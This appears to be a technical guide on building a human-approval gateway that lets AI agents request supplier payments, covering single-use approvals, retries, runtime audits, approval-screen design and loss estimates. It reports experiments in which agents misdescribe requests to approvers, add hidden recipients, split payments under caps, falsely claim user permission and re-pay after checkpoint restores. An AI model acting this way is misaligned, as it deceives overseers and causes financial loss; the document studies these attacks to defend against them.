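The gateway may crash after consuming the approval but before paying the supplier the 4,800 euros, or after paying but before the bank's reply arrives. In both cases, the row is marked "consumed" with an unknown outcome, so after a restart the gateway cannot tell from its own records whether the payment was made. A lost network connection has the same effect without a crash.

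Consuming the approval before paying gives at-most-once execution, so a crash between the two steps can leave the invoice unpaid. Paying first gives at-least-once execution, because a crash before the approval is consumed leaves it usable after the bank has paid. Consuming first is better for invoices, since a supplier will send a reminder about a missing payment but may not report a duplicate. Neither order guarantees exactly one payment, because the gateway's database and the bank's ledger cannot commit a change together.

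Schrock therefore treats a timeout at the provider as an indeterminate result and rules out blind retries. A valid approval is evidence that the officer agreed to the payment, but it doesn't show whether the bank has made it.

### Retrying with a key derived from the approval

The gateway can resolve an unknown outcome if the bank supports idempotency keys, which are identifiers that senders attach to requests. The bank stores its first result under each key. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns that result without making another transfer.

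The pseudocode uses the approval identifier as the key. If the bank requires a particular format, the gateway can hash the identifier together with a fixed label, which gives the same key on every retry. After a crash, the gateway resends the stored request with the same key. The bank pays if it never received the first attempt and otherwise returns the original result.

The retry does not use the approval a second time, because the row stays "consumed" and the request and key stay the same. The officer has not signed the key directly, but the signature covers the identifier from which the gateway derives the key, and the key does not alter the payment.

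The gateway should choose the key, not the agent. Zheng and colleagues ran the coding agent Claude Code with the language model Qwen3-32B against a simulated bank that recognised duplicates by a reference the agent supplied. After a transfer, they restored the agent to a checkpoint, which is a saved earlier state. In all 10 trials, the agent repeated the transfer with a new reference and the bank accepted it as a new payment. There were no duplicates in 10 trials without a restore. Setting the model's randomness to zero does not reliably prevent this, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output. The experiment covers one model and one simulated bank, but a key from the gateway avoids the problem for any model.

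A key computed only from the amount and the supplier would cause the opposite problem. If the company really owed the same supplier 4,800 euros twice, the bank would treat the second payment as a retry of the first.

An agent that has lost a reply sends the gateway only the approval identifier and receives the current status and outcome. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes the same behaviour for requests to access company data. If the system has saved a request but its answer never arrives, the same authenticated caller can resend the request unchanged, and the system returns the original tracking number instead of opening a second request. A request for different data or a different level of access needs a new confirmation.

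This leaves one way to pay twice. An agent restored to a point before it submitted invoice INV-2093 no longer has the identifier A-5521, so it submits the invoice as a new request, which gets a new approval identifier and key. If the officer approves it, the bank pays twice even though each approval worked only once. The gateway can prevent this by allowing only one live or completed request per supplier and invoice number, and returning the existing approval if the agent submits the invoice again. Requests to pay an invoice in instalments then also need an instalment number.

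Zheng and colleagues propose a more general remedy, in which a language model compares each call after a restore with a log of earlier calls. They have not built it, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call or be compromised by an attacker. For invoices, comparing numbers exactly is simpler and more reliable.

The bank may delete idempotency keys after some time, so the gateway has to stop retrying before then. If the bank does not support idempotency keys, the gateway can search the account's transactions for the payment reference. Finding it shows that the payment went through. If the search finds nothing, the bank may still be processing the payment, so a person should decide what to do before anyone requests a new approval.

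### Expiry and clock error

An expiry time limits how long an unused approval remains usable. It doesn't make the approval single-use, because two workers can both use it before it expires. Kodathala and colleagues leave expiry out of their Tamarin model because the unique approval identifier is enough for the proof.

Schrock's example allows 15 minutes, and Tsipursky's example in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock* allows five for a narrowly defined action. Neither gives data for choosing a length. The period has to include the time the officer needs to notice and read the request, which may be long. The gateway can therefore set a generous expiry time in the request and add its own shorter limit between signature and consumption.

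Clock errors change how long an approval remains usable. If one machine sets the expiry time and another checks it, and each clock is wrong by at most *ε*, an approval with a nominal lifetime *L* remains usable for between *L* − 2*ε* and *L* + 2*ε*. With a lifetime of 15 minutes and clocks that may be off by one minute, the range is 13 to 17 minutes. If the same clock sets and checks the time, a constant error cancels out. The pseudocode therefore uses the database's time instead of the worker's, and the gateway should also set the expiry time from the database's clock.

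Setting the clock back is more dangerous because it can make expired approvals valid again. The gateway should therefore regularly write "expired" into the rows of approvals whose time has run out. Those approvals then stay unusable whatever time the clock shows.

The gateway should check an approval's expiry when it consumes the approval, not when it retries a payment it has already started. If the officer's approval was valid when consumed, the gateway may query the bank for the outcome an hour later with the same key.

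### Restored backups

A consumed approval stays consumed only as long as the database keeps the record. Suppose an administrator makes a backup at 12:00, when A-5521 is "approved", and the gateway pays the invoice at 12:01. If the database fails at 12:05 and the administrator restores the backup, A-5521 is "approved" again.

This has happened in production software. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 report that a single-use token in HashiCorp Vault, a system for storing secrets, reappeared after an administrator restored a snapshot.

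Short expiry times help with old backups. If approvals last 15 minutes, every approval in last night's backup has expired by morning. They don't help when a standby database takes over after a failure and has missed the last few seconds of changes, because the affected approvals haven't expired yet. The database can prevent this by confirming that an approval has been used only after the standby has saved that change too, but this makes every payment slightly slower.

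After any restore that may have lost data, the gateway should mark all pending and approved rows as expired before it accepts requests. The officer may have to approve a few invoices again. The company should also compare the restored table with the bank's transactions since the backup, because the gateway may have lost records of invoices the bank has already paid.

Restoring the agent from a checkpoint is less of a problem if the gateway keeps the consumption record. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, point out that a checkpoint does not restore the outside world, so an approval stored with the agent's state can cover a second payment. There is little research on such recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

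### Several gateways

A company may run one gateway in Frankfurt and another in Dublin, each with its own database. If both databases contain approval A-5521, each gateway can consume its own copy, and the supplier receives two payments totaling 9,600 euros even though both conditional updates worked correctly.

Schrock therefore promises single use only within one shared atomic consumption domain, a group of executors that all rely on the same record and change it in one indivisible step. This promise does not cover an independent executor with a separate record.

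The draft defines a receipt that an auditor can check offline. It contains the action, the signatures, a record of consumption and a proof that the receipt is in a signed log. The auditor can establish that an enrolled key signed this payment and that someone recorded the approval as consumed. But Schrock states that an offline receipt cannot prove that no other executor consumed the same approval. To rule that out, the auditor needs the records of every gateway that could have accepted the approval, or the bank's own ledger.

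The company can let both gateways use one database, but then a gateway that loses its connection to the database has to stop making payments. Alternatively, it can name one gateway in each approval. The draft has an audience field for this purpose, which each verifier must compare with its own configured identifier. Dublin then refuses an approval meant for Frankfurt, but if Frankfurt fails, the officer has to approve the payment again. Both options reduce availability somewhat. The shared database is usually easier for a company with few payments, because the officer never has to know which gateway will pay.

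If both gateways use the approval identifier as the idempotency key for the same bank account, the bank provides another shared record. This is a useful second safeguard, but it lasts only as long as the bank keeps the keys.

The latest version of the Schrock draft, number 12, dates from August 2026 and expires on 17 February 2027. Its header gives its intended status as standards track, but the IETF's entry for version 11, a week older, lists the draft as an individual submission with no publication stream and no intended status. The author works for EMILIA Protocol, the company behind the format.

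The draft's formal models support its claim about single use. When the author removed the step that consumes an approval from one model, the Tamarin program found a replay. The models do not cover clock accuracy or prove that a payment happens exactly once at the bank. The reference code leaves the permanent database to the builder, so a company that adopts the format still has to do most of the work described in this section itself.

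### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Many developers will start with the approval function of an existing agent runtime, the software that runs an agent's steps and tool calls. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published an audit of ten such runtimes. They wrote one test program per runtime and ran it in an isolated environment, replacing the language model with a stub so that the model's answers could not affect the results.

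The researchers ran these programs against nine runtimes. They only read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw, because its main loop needs a real model. CrewAI and AutoGen each have a general function for human input and a separate approval gate, so the results have twelve rows. The audit excludes Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, which are proprietary. The researchers wrote manual test procedures for these three but did not run them.

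The counts also exclude 32 individual results that rested on reading code or documentation. An approval function inside the agent's own process is by definition not independent of the agent, so the counts do not include its failure on the independence test as a measurement.

A runtime passed the binding test if neither a caller of its resume function nor someone with write access to its stored state could change the approved action. It passed partially if someone with write access could change the action but a caller could not, and it failed if a caller could. Single use was tested by repeating the same call, trying the approval on another call, and rolling the run back to an earlier state before repeating the original call.

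| Runtime | Binding | Single use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Pass | Runs again after a rollback |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Fail | Runs again after a rollback |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partial | Runs again after a rollback |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Fail | Runs again after a rollback |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Fail | Runs again after a rollback |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, approval gate | Fail, low severity | Pass |
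| AutoGen 0.7.5, approval gate | Pass | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Pass | Not applicable |

Of the eight rows in which binding was measurable, three passed, one was partial and four failed. The four rows in which it was not measurable are OpenClaw, the general input functions of CrewAI and AutoGen, and smolagents, which has no approval function.

In five rows, an approval took effect again after a rollback. These runtimes record an approval's use in the run's own state, so rolling back the run also erases that record. The approval itself has no nonce or expiry time. The two gates that passed require a new approval for every call.

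Results can change between versions. When an approved call was simply repeated, Agno 3.0.9 and 3.0.10 executed it twice, whereas 3.1.3 executed it once. The rollback still caused a second execution in 3.1.3.

No runtime limited the number of pending approvals in the seven rows where the authors could measure this. The authors also judged that none produced a record a third party could verify. Unlike the results for binding and rollback, this finding is a judgement based on programming interfaces, documentation and code. The runtimes store approvals as unsigned flags, which anyone with write access can change.

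The audit compares these runtimes with its authors' own gateway, and it tested documented functions, not finished products, in which a developer can add a nonce, store approvals separately and let only a trusted service resume a run. Still, Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from problem reports for 12 frameworks, six of which are also in the audit. They found that none of the frameworks guaranteed exactly one execution of a tool call. A builder should therefore use a runtime's approval function to pause the agent, and keep the consumption record in the gateway.

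### Tests for single use

As with binding, the tests should count payments at a mock bank. A race may not appear in every run, so the builder should first run the concurrency test against a deliberately unsafe version that pauses between reading and writing the status. If that version doesn't pay twice, the test is too weak to catch the race.

| Test | Procedure | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Present a consumed approval again, also after restarting the gateway and restoring the agent to a checkpoint | One payment; the gateway returns the original outcome |
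| Final states | Present a denied and an expired approval, then set the clock back and repeat | No payment |
| Concurrency | Release 100 workers on one approval at the same moment, several hundred times | One payment in each round |
| Crash | Stop the gateway before consumption, before payment and before the bank's reply, then restart it | One payment in each case, with the same key on every attempt |
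| Lost submission | Save the request but drop the reply, then submit the same invoice again | One pending approval; the agent receives its identifier |
| Restore | Back up an approved row, pay the invoice, restore the backup and present the approval again | No second payment; the row says "expired" |
| Failover | Switch to the standby database immediately after consumption | No second payment |
| Second gateway | Present the same approval to both gateways at once | One payment in total |

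Biometric Update recommends running a version of the lost-reply test before any release. The restore and failover tests should also run with the bank's duplicate detection switched off, because it could hide a fault in the gateway.

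## Showing the approver what will be signed

A gateway that binds each approval to one request and accepts it only once will pay exactly what the finance officer signed. But the phone may have displayed something different. If the screen showed 480 euros and the key signed a request for 4,800, the signature is still valid and the supplier receives 4,800.

The signature proves that the officer's key signed digest *d*. As Kodathala and colleagues point out, it proves that the officer saw the request behind *d* only if the page displayed that request correctly. Gervais adds that even a well-designed process cannot prove that a person understood a decision or made it freely. The gateway can store with each approval the displayed text and the version of the page's code, which helps if the officer later disputes a payment. But this is the company's own record, and the officer's signature doesn't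 cover it.

### A passkey approval step by step

Passkeys follow WebAuthn, a web standard whose third version became a W3C recommendation on 25 August 2026. Before the first approval, the officer's phone creates a key pair for the gateway's web domain, and the gateway stores the public key. If an agent registered a key before the person did, it could approve its own requests. The gateway of Kodathala and colleagues therefore accepts a person's first passkey only with a one-time token that reaches the person by another route.

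The approval of the invoice then takes five steps.

1. The agent submits the request and receives only the identifier A-5521. The gateway sends it neither the challenge nor the text of the approval screen.
2. The officer opens the approval page on the phone, which loads it directly from the gateway. The page displays the payment and contains the challenge *c*, which commits to *d*.
3. The officer taps "Approve". The browser writes *c* and the page's web origin into a short record called the client data, and passes a hash of this record to the authenticator, the part of the phone that holds the passkey.
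4. The authenticator asks for a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. It then signs the hash together with its own authenticator data, which contains a hash of the gateway's domain and a set of flags.
5. The gateway checks the signature, the challenge, the origin, the domain and the flags, and marks A-5521 as approved.

With *K* for the client data and *A* for the authenticator data, the signature is

*s* = Sign(*A* ‖ *H*(*K*)),

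where ‖ joins two byte strings. Joining an amount to a reference number was ambiguous, but *H*(*K*) always has 32 bytes and comes last, so there is only one way to split the result. The signature therefore fixes *K* and, with it, the challenge *c*.

Two of the flags concern the person, and neither contains any information about the payment. User presence means that somebody interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it. User verification means that the authenticator also checked a PIN, a password or a biometric, but the flag doesn't show which. The gateway should require both, because a touch alone could come from anyone holding the phone. Gervais notes that NIST, the US standards agency, requires an explicit gesture for face recognition, such as tapping a button, because a front camera can capture a face during ordinary use.

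The authenticator does not display *c*, and the officer could not interpret a hash, so the officer has to rely on what the page shows. Kodathala and colleagues removed from their Tamarin model the assumption that the page shows the request belonging to its challenge. Tamarin found the expected attack, in which the page displays one payment and obtains a signature for another. The proof about which digest the key had signed still held. The agent cannot carry out this attack itself, because their gateway refuses the agent's credential at every step of the approval, but someone who can change the page's code can.

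### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, authorised signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of its own wallets. Bybit (2025) announced that an attacker had masked the signing interface and that more than 400,000 ether and staked ether, worth over $1.5 billion, had gone to an unknown address. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

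The wallet required at least three signatures, which the signers gave through a web application from an outside provider, Safe. In a press release six days later, Bybit (2025) reported that the attackers had got into Safe's systems with a Safe developer's compromised credentials. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reported that the security firm Sygnia had so far found no compromise of Bybit's own infrastructure. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the altered application worked normally except when Bybit moved money from this wallet. In that case, it showed the signers the intended transfer but submitted a different request for them to sign, and their signatures on that request gave the attackers control of the wallet.

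The signatures were genuine and covered the request that ran. Binding them to the exact request gave no protection because the signers had never seen that request. Requiring three signers instead of one did not help, because all three relied on the same application.

The signers could also view the transaction on their hardware wallets, small devices that hold the signing keys. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Bybit's chief executive, who signed last, said he had not checked the transaction on his device. But checking might not have been enough. Rivas and colleagues compared how typical wallets would display the intended and altered requests, and found the two easy to confuse because the important part was encoded program data. Bybit had also made a legitimate transaction of a similar kind in January.

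Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers use a script on a separate, secure machine to compute the hash, then compare it byte by byte with the one on the hardware wallet. This is reasonable for a few very large transfers, but an officer approving forty invoices a day would probably soon stop doing it. Gervais mentions that NIST no longer accepts login prompts that ask users to compare two codes and approve, because users may approve without comparing.

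Rivas and colleagues suggest a more dependable measure, an internal service that checks transactions against fixed policies. The invoice gateway can refuse everything except transfers to accounts in the supplier records, whatever the officer has signed. The approval page should also consist of a few reviewed files on the gateway's own domain, without scripts from other companies.

### Browser windows, device displays and CIBA

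Other designs take the display away from the web page. Secure Payment Confirmation, a W3C draft, gives it to the browser, which shows the payment details in its own window. The signature covers those details, so the bank or gateway can compare them with the transaction it expects. According to Gervais, the specification explicitly considers a merchant who gives the bank one amount and the browser another. If an altered approval page asked the browser to show 480 euros, the signed amount would also be 480 euros, and the gateway would refuse to pay 4,800. The draft covers only payments, so it would not help with an agent that deletes files or sends mail.

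A device with its own display also protects against a compromised computer, as long as the device can decode the request. Rivas and colleagues argue that a wallet limited to the few operations Bybit needed could have produced messages people can read. A gateway limited to a few operations could do the same, because a small display has room for an amount and two account numbers but not for a shell script.

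With CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), the requesting system contacts an authorisation server, which sends an approval request to the person's phone. IBM describes such a flow for AI agents, built with the identity firm Auth0 and Yubico. The approver receives a message such as a request to transfer $500,000 to a named vendor, and for high-risk actions must also touch a YubiKey, Yubico's small hardware security key.

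This moves the question out of the agent's chat window, but an agent that controls the requesting system still controls the text. The touch proves that someone was present, but it counts as a signature over the transfer only if the challenge commits to the transfer's digest. A company can safely use CIBA to notify the officer if the gateway makes the request and the officer then signs as described above.

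| Method | Who displays the details | What the approver signs | What can still mislead the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey on the gateway's page | The page | The digest, through the challenge | An altered page |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | The browser | The payment details shown | A compromised browser or phone |
| Device with its own display | The device | The request it received | Data the device cannot decode |
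| CIBA | An app, from details supplied by the requesting system | Nothing, unless the company adds a signature | A false description from the requesting system |

Most companies will start with the passkey page, because officers already have the phones for it.

### The invoice screen

For the invoice, the page could look like this. The supplier's name, the payment history and the shortened digest are invented.

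```
PAY 4800.00 EUR  from "ACC-0042"  to "ACC-7731"

Supplier record    Northfield Paper
History            11 earlier payments to this account
Requested by       invoice-agent
Action             POST bank/transfers
Valid until        2026-10-07 15:15 UTC

Values supplied by the agent
  arg.amount           "4800.00"     [amount]
  arg.currency         "EUR"         [currency]
  arg.debit_account    "ACC-0042"    [account]
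  arg.payee_account    "ACC-7731"    [account]
  arg.reference        "INV-2093"    [text]

Approval A-5521        Digest 3f9a41c2...8be07d15

> Agent's explanation  (UNTRUSTED, tap to open)

  [ Refuse ]                   [ Approve with passkey ]
```

The gateway builds this text from the stored request, and the agent writes only in the last box. The layout follows the rules that Kodathala and colleagues set for their approval card.

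The title contains the amount and every account involved, including a second payee's, even if the agent put it in an inconspicuous field. The gateway checks whether each recipient has been paid before and adds a warning if not. The supplier's name comes from the gateway's own records. The signature doesn't cover the name unless the request includes the record's version number, so the account number has to stay in the title.

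Each value appears in quotation marks with its type. Without this, the text "true" and the logical value true would look the same even though their digests differ. Names that the agent can choose appear only in the lower section with the prefix "arg.", so an agent cannot make an invented field called "Verified by bank" look like one of the gateway's own labels.

The gateway has a list of ordinary printable characters and replaces everything else with a visible code. This solves the earlier problem of the two forms of é, as long as the list includes the single character but not the separate combining accent. It also exposes a Cyrillic letter in a Latin name, though a legitimate foreign name will occasionally trigger a warning. The gateway shortens a run of blank characters to a marker with a count, and cuts off a very long value with a warning and a button to show the rest. It also shows a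 warning for requests that pass code directly to a command interpreter.

Two different requests must never produce the same screen. Kodathala and colleagues test this automatically by checking that requests with different digests produce different screens. A builder who copies the test should leave the digest line out of the comparison, because it makes any two screens differ in a way no approver will notice.

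Existing products often break these rules. Kodathala and colleagues tested MCP's form-based approval prompts and found that a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical prompts, and both ran after the user accepted. A message with hundreds of invisible characters also reached the user's program unchanged. The MCP specification already directs sensitive requests to a different mode. AP2's sample screen identifies merchants by names they choose themselves, so two merchants can look the same. OpenClaw's approval card does better because it makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of the text.

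### When the agent misdescribes a request

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published experiments on how much such a screen helps. They used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, travel, banking and chat tasks, with planted text meant to make an agent do something else. They replayed the correct tool calls for each task through their gateway and inserted the attacker's calls before the last consequential one. The agent described each inserted call as the one the user had asked for. This gave 609 pairings of a user task with one of 26 attacks.

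The approvers were two programs. One compared the screen with the request the task called for, and the other relied on the agent's text whenever it was visible. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| What the approver saw | Approver who compares | Approver who trusts the agent's text |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Payee and amount only | 0.05 | 0.18 |
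| The full screen with the agent's explanation | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| The full screen without the explanation | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The remaining 0.03 were actions that the gateway's policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. In the banking tasks, which are closest to the invoice example, the comparing approver let through 0.67 of the attacks when shown the agent's description and none when shown the full screen.

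The fall from 0.54 to 0.03 is an upper limit on the benefit, because the comparing program already had the gateway's rendering of the correct request. The paper describes this comparison as circular and better than any person could manage. The trusting approver is the opposite extreme, so the full screen predictably changed nothing while the agent's text was still there. Another programmed approver overlooked some differences with assumed probabilities. In a separate scripted attack with a false description, its error rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10. All these results depend on how the approvers were programmed, but they show that adding correct information is not enough for someone who reads only the agent's summary.

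Removing the explanation is therefore the safer default for invoices. The officer needs the amount, the accounts and the purchase order, and the gateway can supply all three. An explanation may be worth having for an unfamiliar shell command, in a closed box below the facts.

Confirming on a separate phone gave the same result as a trusted confirmation on the agent's own machine in every AgentDojo comparison. But none of the attacks tampered with that machine's display, so the experiment could not have shown the phone's main advantage.

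An approval screen can also offer a standing grant, which allows similar requests in future. In a test where the agent tried to use a standing grant for a new recipient, offering the option reduced the agent's success rate from 0.20 to zero with an approver that overlooked some differences. With a careless approver, it raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.70, because one careless tap also approved the later uses. If the invoice screen offers a standing grant at all, it should show the grant's limits and ask for a separate decision.

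### Language models as approvers

Some agent products now send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 bad requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. Each model received the user's original instruction and one of three views: the agent's description, the full screen, or the full screen without the explanation. Four runs per view gave 6,120 decisions.

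The models refused 30% of the bad requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the full screen, and every model improved. In one example, the agent sent the report the user had asked for but added a hidden copy to a stranger. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the agent's description, which did not mention the copy, and all 15 refused it when the screen listed both recipients. With the full screen, the refusal rate was lowest, at 88%, for requests in which the agent had replaced a value with a similar one, such as an account number with two digits swapped.

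The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the full screen, compared with none when shown the description. In 88 of the 103 refusals, they cited placeholder text in the test messages, which was visible only on the full screen. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%. The placeholders could also have inflated the 0.98 catch rate, but it would still be 0.92 if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss.

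The explanation hardly affected the models, unlike the programmed approver that trusted the agent's text. Removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The sample is small and the authors wrote the requests themselves, so differences between individual models mean little.

A model can check invoices before the officer sees them, as long as it runs outside the agent's reach and gets the gateway's screen instead of the agent's summary. It should also receive the purchase order directly from the company's records, because an agent that supplied the order could make it match the payment.

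### How people decide

The experiments above had no human subjects. The closest human evidence comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer judged six harmless and six unsafe requests from an agent.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
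|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's original instruction and a log of earlier steps added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Two thirds of the unsafe requests were harmful only in combination with earlier steps, so the 43.3% is weaker evidence against approvals that show exact arguments than it appears. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to send summary totals to an auditor, and the agent attaches a file it built from the raw invoice data. The recipient and the file name look fine, and nothing in the request itself reveals the problem.

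The other third could be recognised from the request alone, but volunteers who had the full log still approved 10 of 40 of these, and those with the stated consequence approved 7 of 40. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people miss far more than the comparing program did. An agent that can keep asking has more chances to get a mistaken approval.

The last screen did better than the log, but after statistical adjustment the difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, which includes no difference. The study was not preregistered, and the authors had designed the last screen themselves. It is plausible that showing more relevant information helps, but the benefit of going from the log to the last screen is uncertain. The extra information also takes time to review. At these speeds, forty requests a day would take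 about 22 minutes with the last screen and 11 with the short description.

In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 cryptocurrency wallet users. 78% said they check the amount and 71% the recipient, but few looked at fields such as the expiry time. About 64% relied mainly on a familiar interface or brand. In a second study, 30 people saw simulated signing screens, and 40% would have signed a phishing request, nearly as many as the 43% who would have signed an ordinary spending request. In the main experiment, with 128 participants, a prototype that translated requests into plain language helped people identify risky signatures and reduced their mental effort.

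These users were not finance officers, and the first study relied on their own reports of their habits. Still, the results support putting the amount and the account in the title, where people already look. A field that few people read, such as the debit account, needs a visible warning when its value is unusual.

The invoice screen should also show whether the payment matches the purchase order. A line such as "Purchase order: 4800.00 EUR to ACC-7731, matches" saves the officer from looking up the order, and a mismatch should appear above the approval button. The gateway has to make this comparison from the company's own records and link to the order so that the officer can check it. If the gateway lacks the data, the screen should show "not checked". The screen should never present a missing warning as a sign that the payment is safe, because automatic checks also miss things. The monitor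 behind the consequence screen of Hossain and colleagues detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test.

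## What a stolen agent key can still do

Moving the bank token to the gateway leaves the agent with a much weaker credential. But a thief who copies the agent key can still do everything the gateway allows without approval, and can send requests to the finance officer in the hope that one is approved by mistake. A rough calculation shows which settings determine the size of the loss.

### The loss over one weekend

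Suppose the theft happens at 18:00 on a Friday and the company notices at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later. All the figures in this calculation are assumptions. In the simple design, the stolen key is the bank token itself, which allows 60 payments an hour of up to 10,000 euros each:

60 × 63 × 10,000 = 37,800,000 euros

The thief can take 37.8 million euros or the account balance, whichever is less, unless the bank's own fraud checks intervene.

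With the approval scheme, payments above 200 euros need the officer's signature, and the gateway caps unapproved payments at 1,000 euros a day. The weekend touches four calendar days. The thief also gets three requests for 10,000 euros in front of the officer, who wrongly approves 5% of such requests:

daily cap × days + requests × error rate × amount = 1,000 × 4 + 3 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 4,000 + 1,500 euros

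The thief can be sure of the 4,000 euros, but the 1,500 is an average. If the officer's mistakes are independent, there is an 86% chance that all three requests fail and a 14% chance that the company loses at least 10,000 euros. The worst-case loss is 34,000 euros, which is fairer to compare with 37.8 million because both are maximums.

Late detection also costs less with the agent key. Each further day adds 1,000 euros plus whatever the officer approves by mistake, compared with up to 600,000 euros for each further hour with the bank token.

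The 200-euro threshold has no effect on this total. If the company lowered it to 100 euros, the thief would make ten small payments a day instead of five. The total does depend on how the gateway counts days, because a calendar-day cap resets at midnight. With a cap over any 24 hours, the thief could take the full capped amount only three times in 63 hours, for a total of 3,000 euros.

### Other error rates and caps

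An error rate of 5% may be optimistic, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much worse even with the best screen. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Those who decided on every action separately approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond their instructions.

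| Error rate | Chance that at least one of three requests succeeds | Expected loss through approvals | Expected total with a 1,000-euro cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 300 euros | 4,300 euros |
| 5% | 14% | 1,500 euros | 5,500 euros |
| 24.2% (best screen, Hossain and colleagues) | 56% | 7,260 euros | 11,260 euros |
| 40.3% (every action approved separately, Yan) | 79% | 12,090 euros | 16,090 euros |
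| 55.0% (short description, Hossain and colleagues) | 91% | 16,500 euros | 20,500 euros |

These rates are only a rough guide to how often a finance officer would approve an unrequested payment. Yan's average includes an unrequested phone call to the airport, which 30 of 34 people allowed. People allowed the two unrequested purchases, of 12 and 25 dollars, about a third of the time, and they might check a request for 10,000 euros more carefully.

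The cap can affect losses as much as the officer does. Raising it to 5,000 euros a day gives the thief 20,000 euros with certainty, more than the expected loss through approvals in any row of the table. With a cap of zero, the thief gets nothing without a signature, but the officer has to approve every small invoice and may read each one less carefully.

### What the thief can do without approval

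The calculation doesn't cover what the thief can read. If the agent key gives access to supplier records and old invoices, the thief can copy them as fast as the gateway allows, and a forged invoice with the right order number is more likely to deceive the officer. Kodathala and colleagues exclude leaks through permitted reads from their threat model, so a builder has to limit separately which records the agent can read and how many.

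The thief can also split a large payment into small ones. In one of the paper's scripted scenarios, an agent split 500 dollars into ten payments of 50. This always worked when the gateway checked only individual payments and never worked when it also limited the total. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, describes the same weakness in rules for single transactions and adds that colluding agents can spread the payments among themselves while each stays within its limits.

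The gateway must add up payments over a long enough period. By default, the gateway described by Kodathala and colleagues requires approval once a user exceeds five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes. This stops a quick burst, but 63 hours contain 378 such periods. Without another limit, a thief who spread out the payments could take up to 75,600 dollars in that time, so a short period needs a daily cap as well.

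A policy can also fail because it relies on the agent's own claims. In another scenario, the gateway allowed the agent to write to its memory if a user had requested it, and the agent claimed that one had. The write succeeded under every approval method because the gateway did not require approval for it.

Finally, the thief can block payments. If the gateway allows only one live request per invoice, the thief can block the real request for INV-2093 by submitting a false one first. If the gateway locks an agent out after several refusals, the thief can cause a lockout by sending requests that will be refused. The thief can also hold up small invoices by using up the daily cap. The company then pays some suppliers late, which is much easier to put right than a transfer to a stranger.

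### Repeated requests

The calculation allowed the thief three requests. If the error rate is 5% and mistakes are independent, a thief who can make 14 requests has a better than even chance that at least one succeeds. Limiting the number of requests is therefore as important as improving the screen.

Kodathala and colleagues tested up to 30 different harmful requests in one session. They used the programmed approver that overlooks some differences, and assumed it would miss a change in the part of an email address before the @ sign 20% of the time. Without limits, the agent always got an approval eventually. With limits, it still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials under the designs that bind the approval to the request. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, and the 95% interval for the default settings runs from 39% to 78%. By comparison, three independent attempts at a 20% miss rate would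 get at least one approval 49% of the time.

The default settings allow one pending approval per session, three per user and six calls a minute, merge identical requests, and lock the agent out after three refusals. The lockout is looser than a limit of three requests because mistaken approvals don't count towards it. If the thief can continue until the third refusal, the expected number of mistaken approvals is 3*e*/(1 − *e*), where *e* is the error rate. The expected loss rises from 1,500 to 1,579 euros at a 5% error rate, and from 16,500 to 36,667 euros at 55%. The gateway should therefore also limit the total amount of approved payments.

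*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) suggests making each repeated request more expensive. Every permission draws on a budget that refills over time, and the cost of a new one is multiplied by

*h* = 1 + *λ* Σ 2^(−*a*/*T*),

where the sum runs over all earlier requests, *a* is the age of each, *T* is a half-life and *λ* sets the strength. Refused requests count too. If *λ* is 1, three requests made a moment ago raise the cost fourfold, and after one half-life the factor has fallen to 2.5. This slows down a thief without shutting the agent out permanently. But a thief can also drain the budget on purpose, and when it reaches zero, the system withdraws all additional permissions.

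Making a request also risks exposing the thief, because an officer who receives a payment request without a matching invoice has good reason to suspect theft. The approval page should therefore have a button that refuses the request and suspends the agent key in one step. A thief who wants to stay unnoticed is then limited to the small payments.

### Choosing which requests need approval

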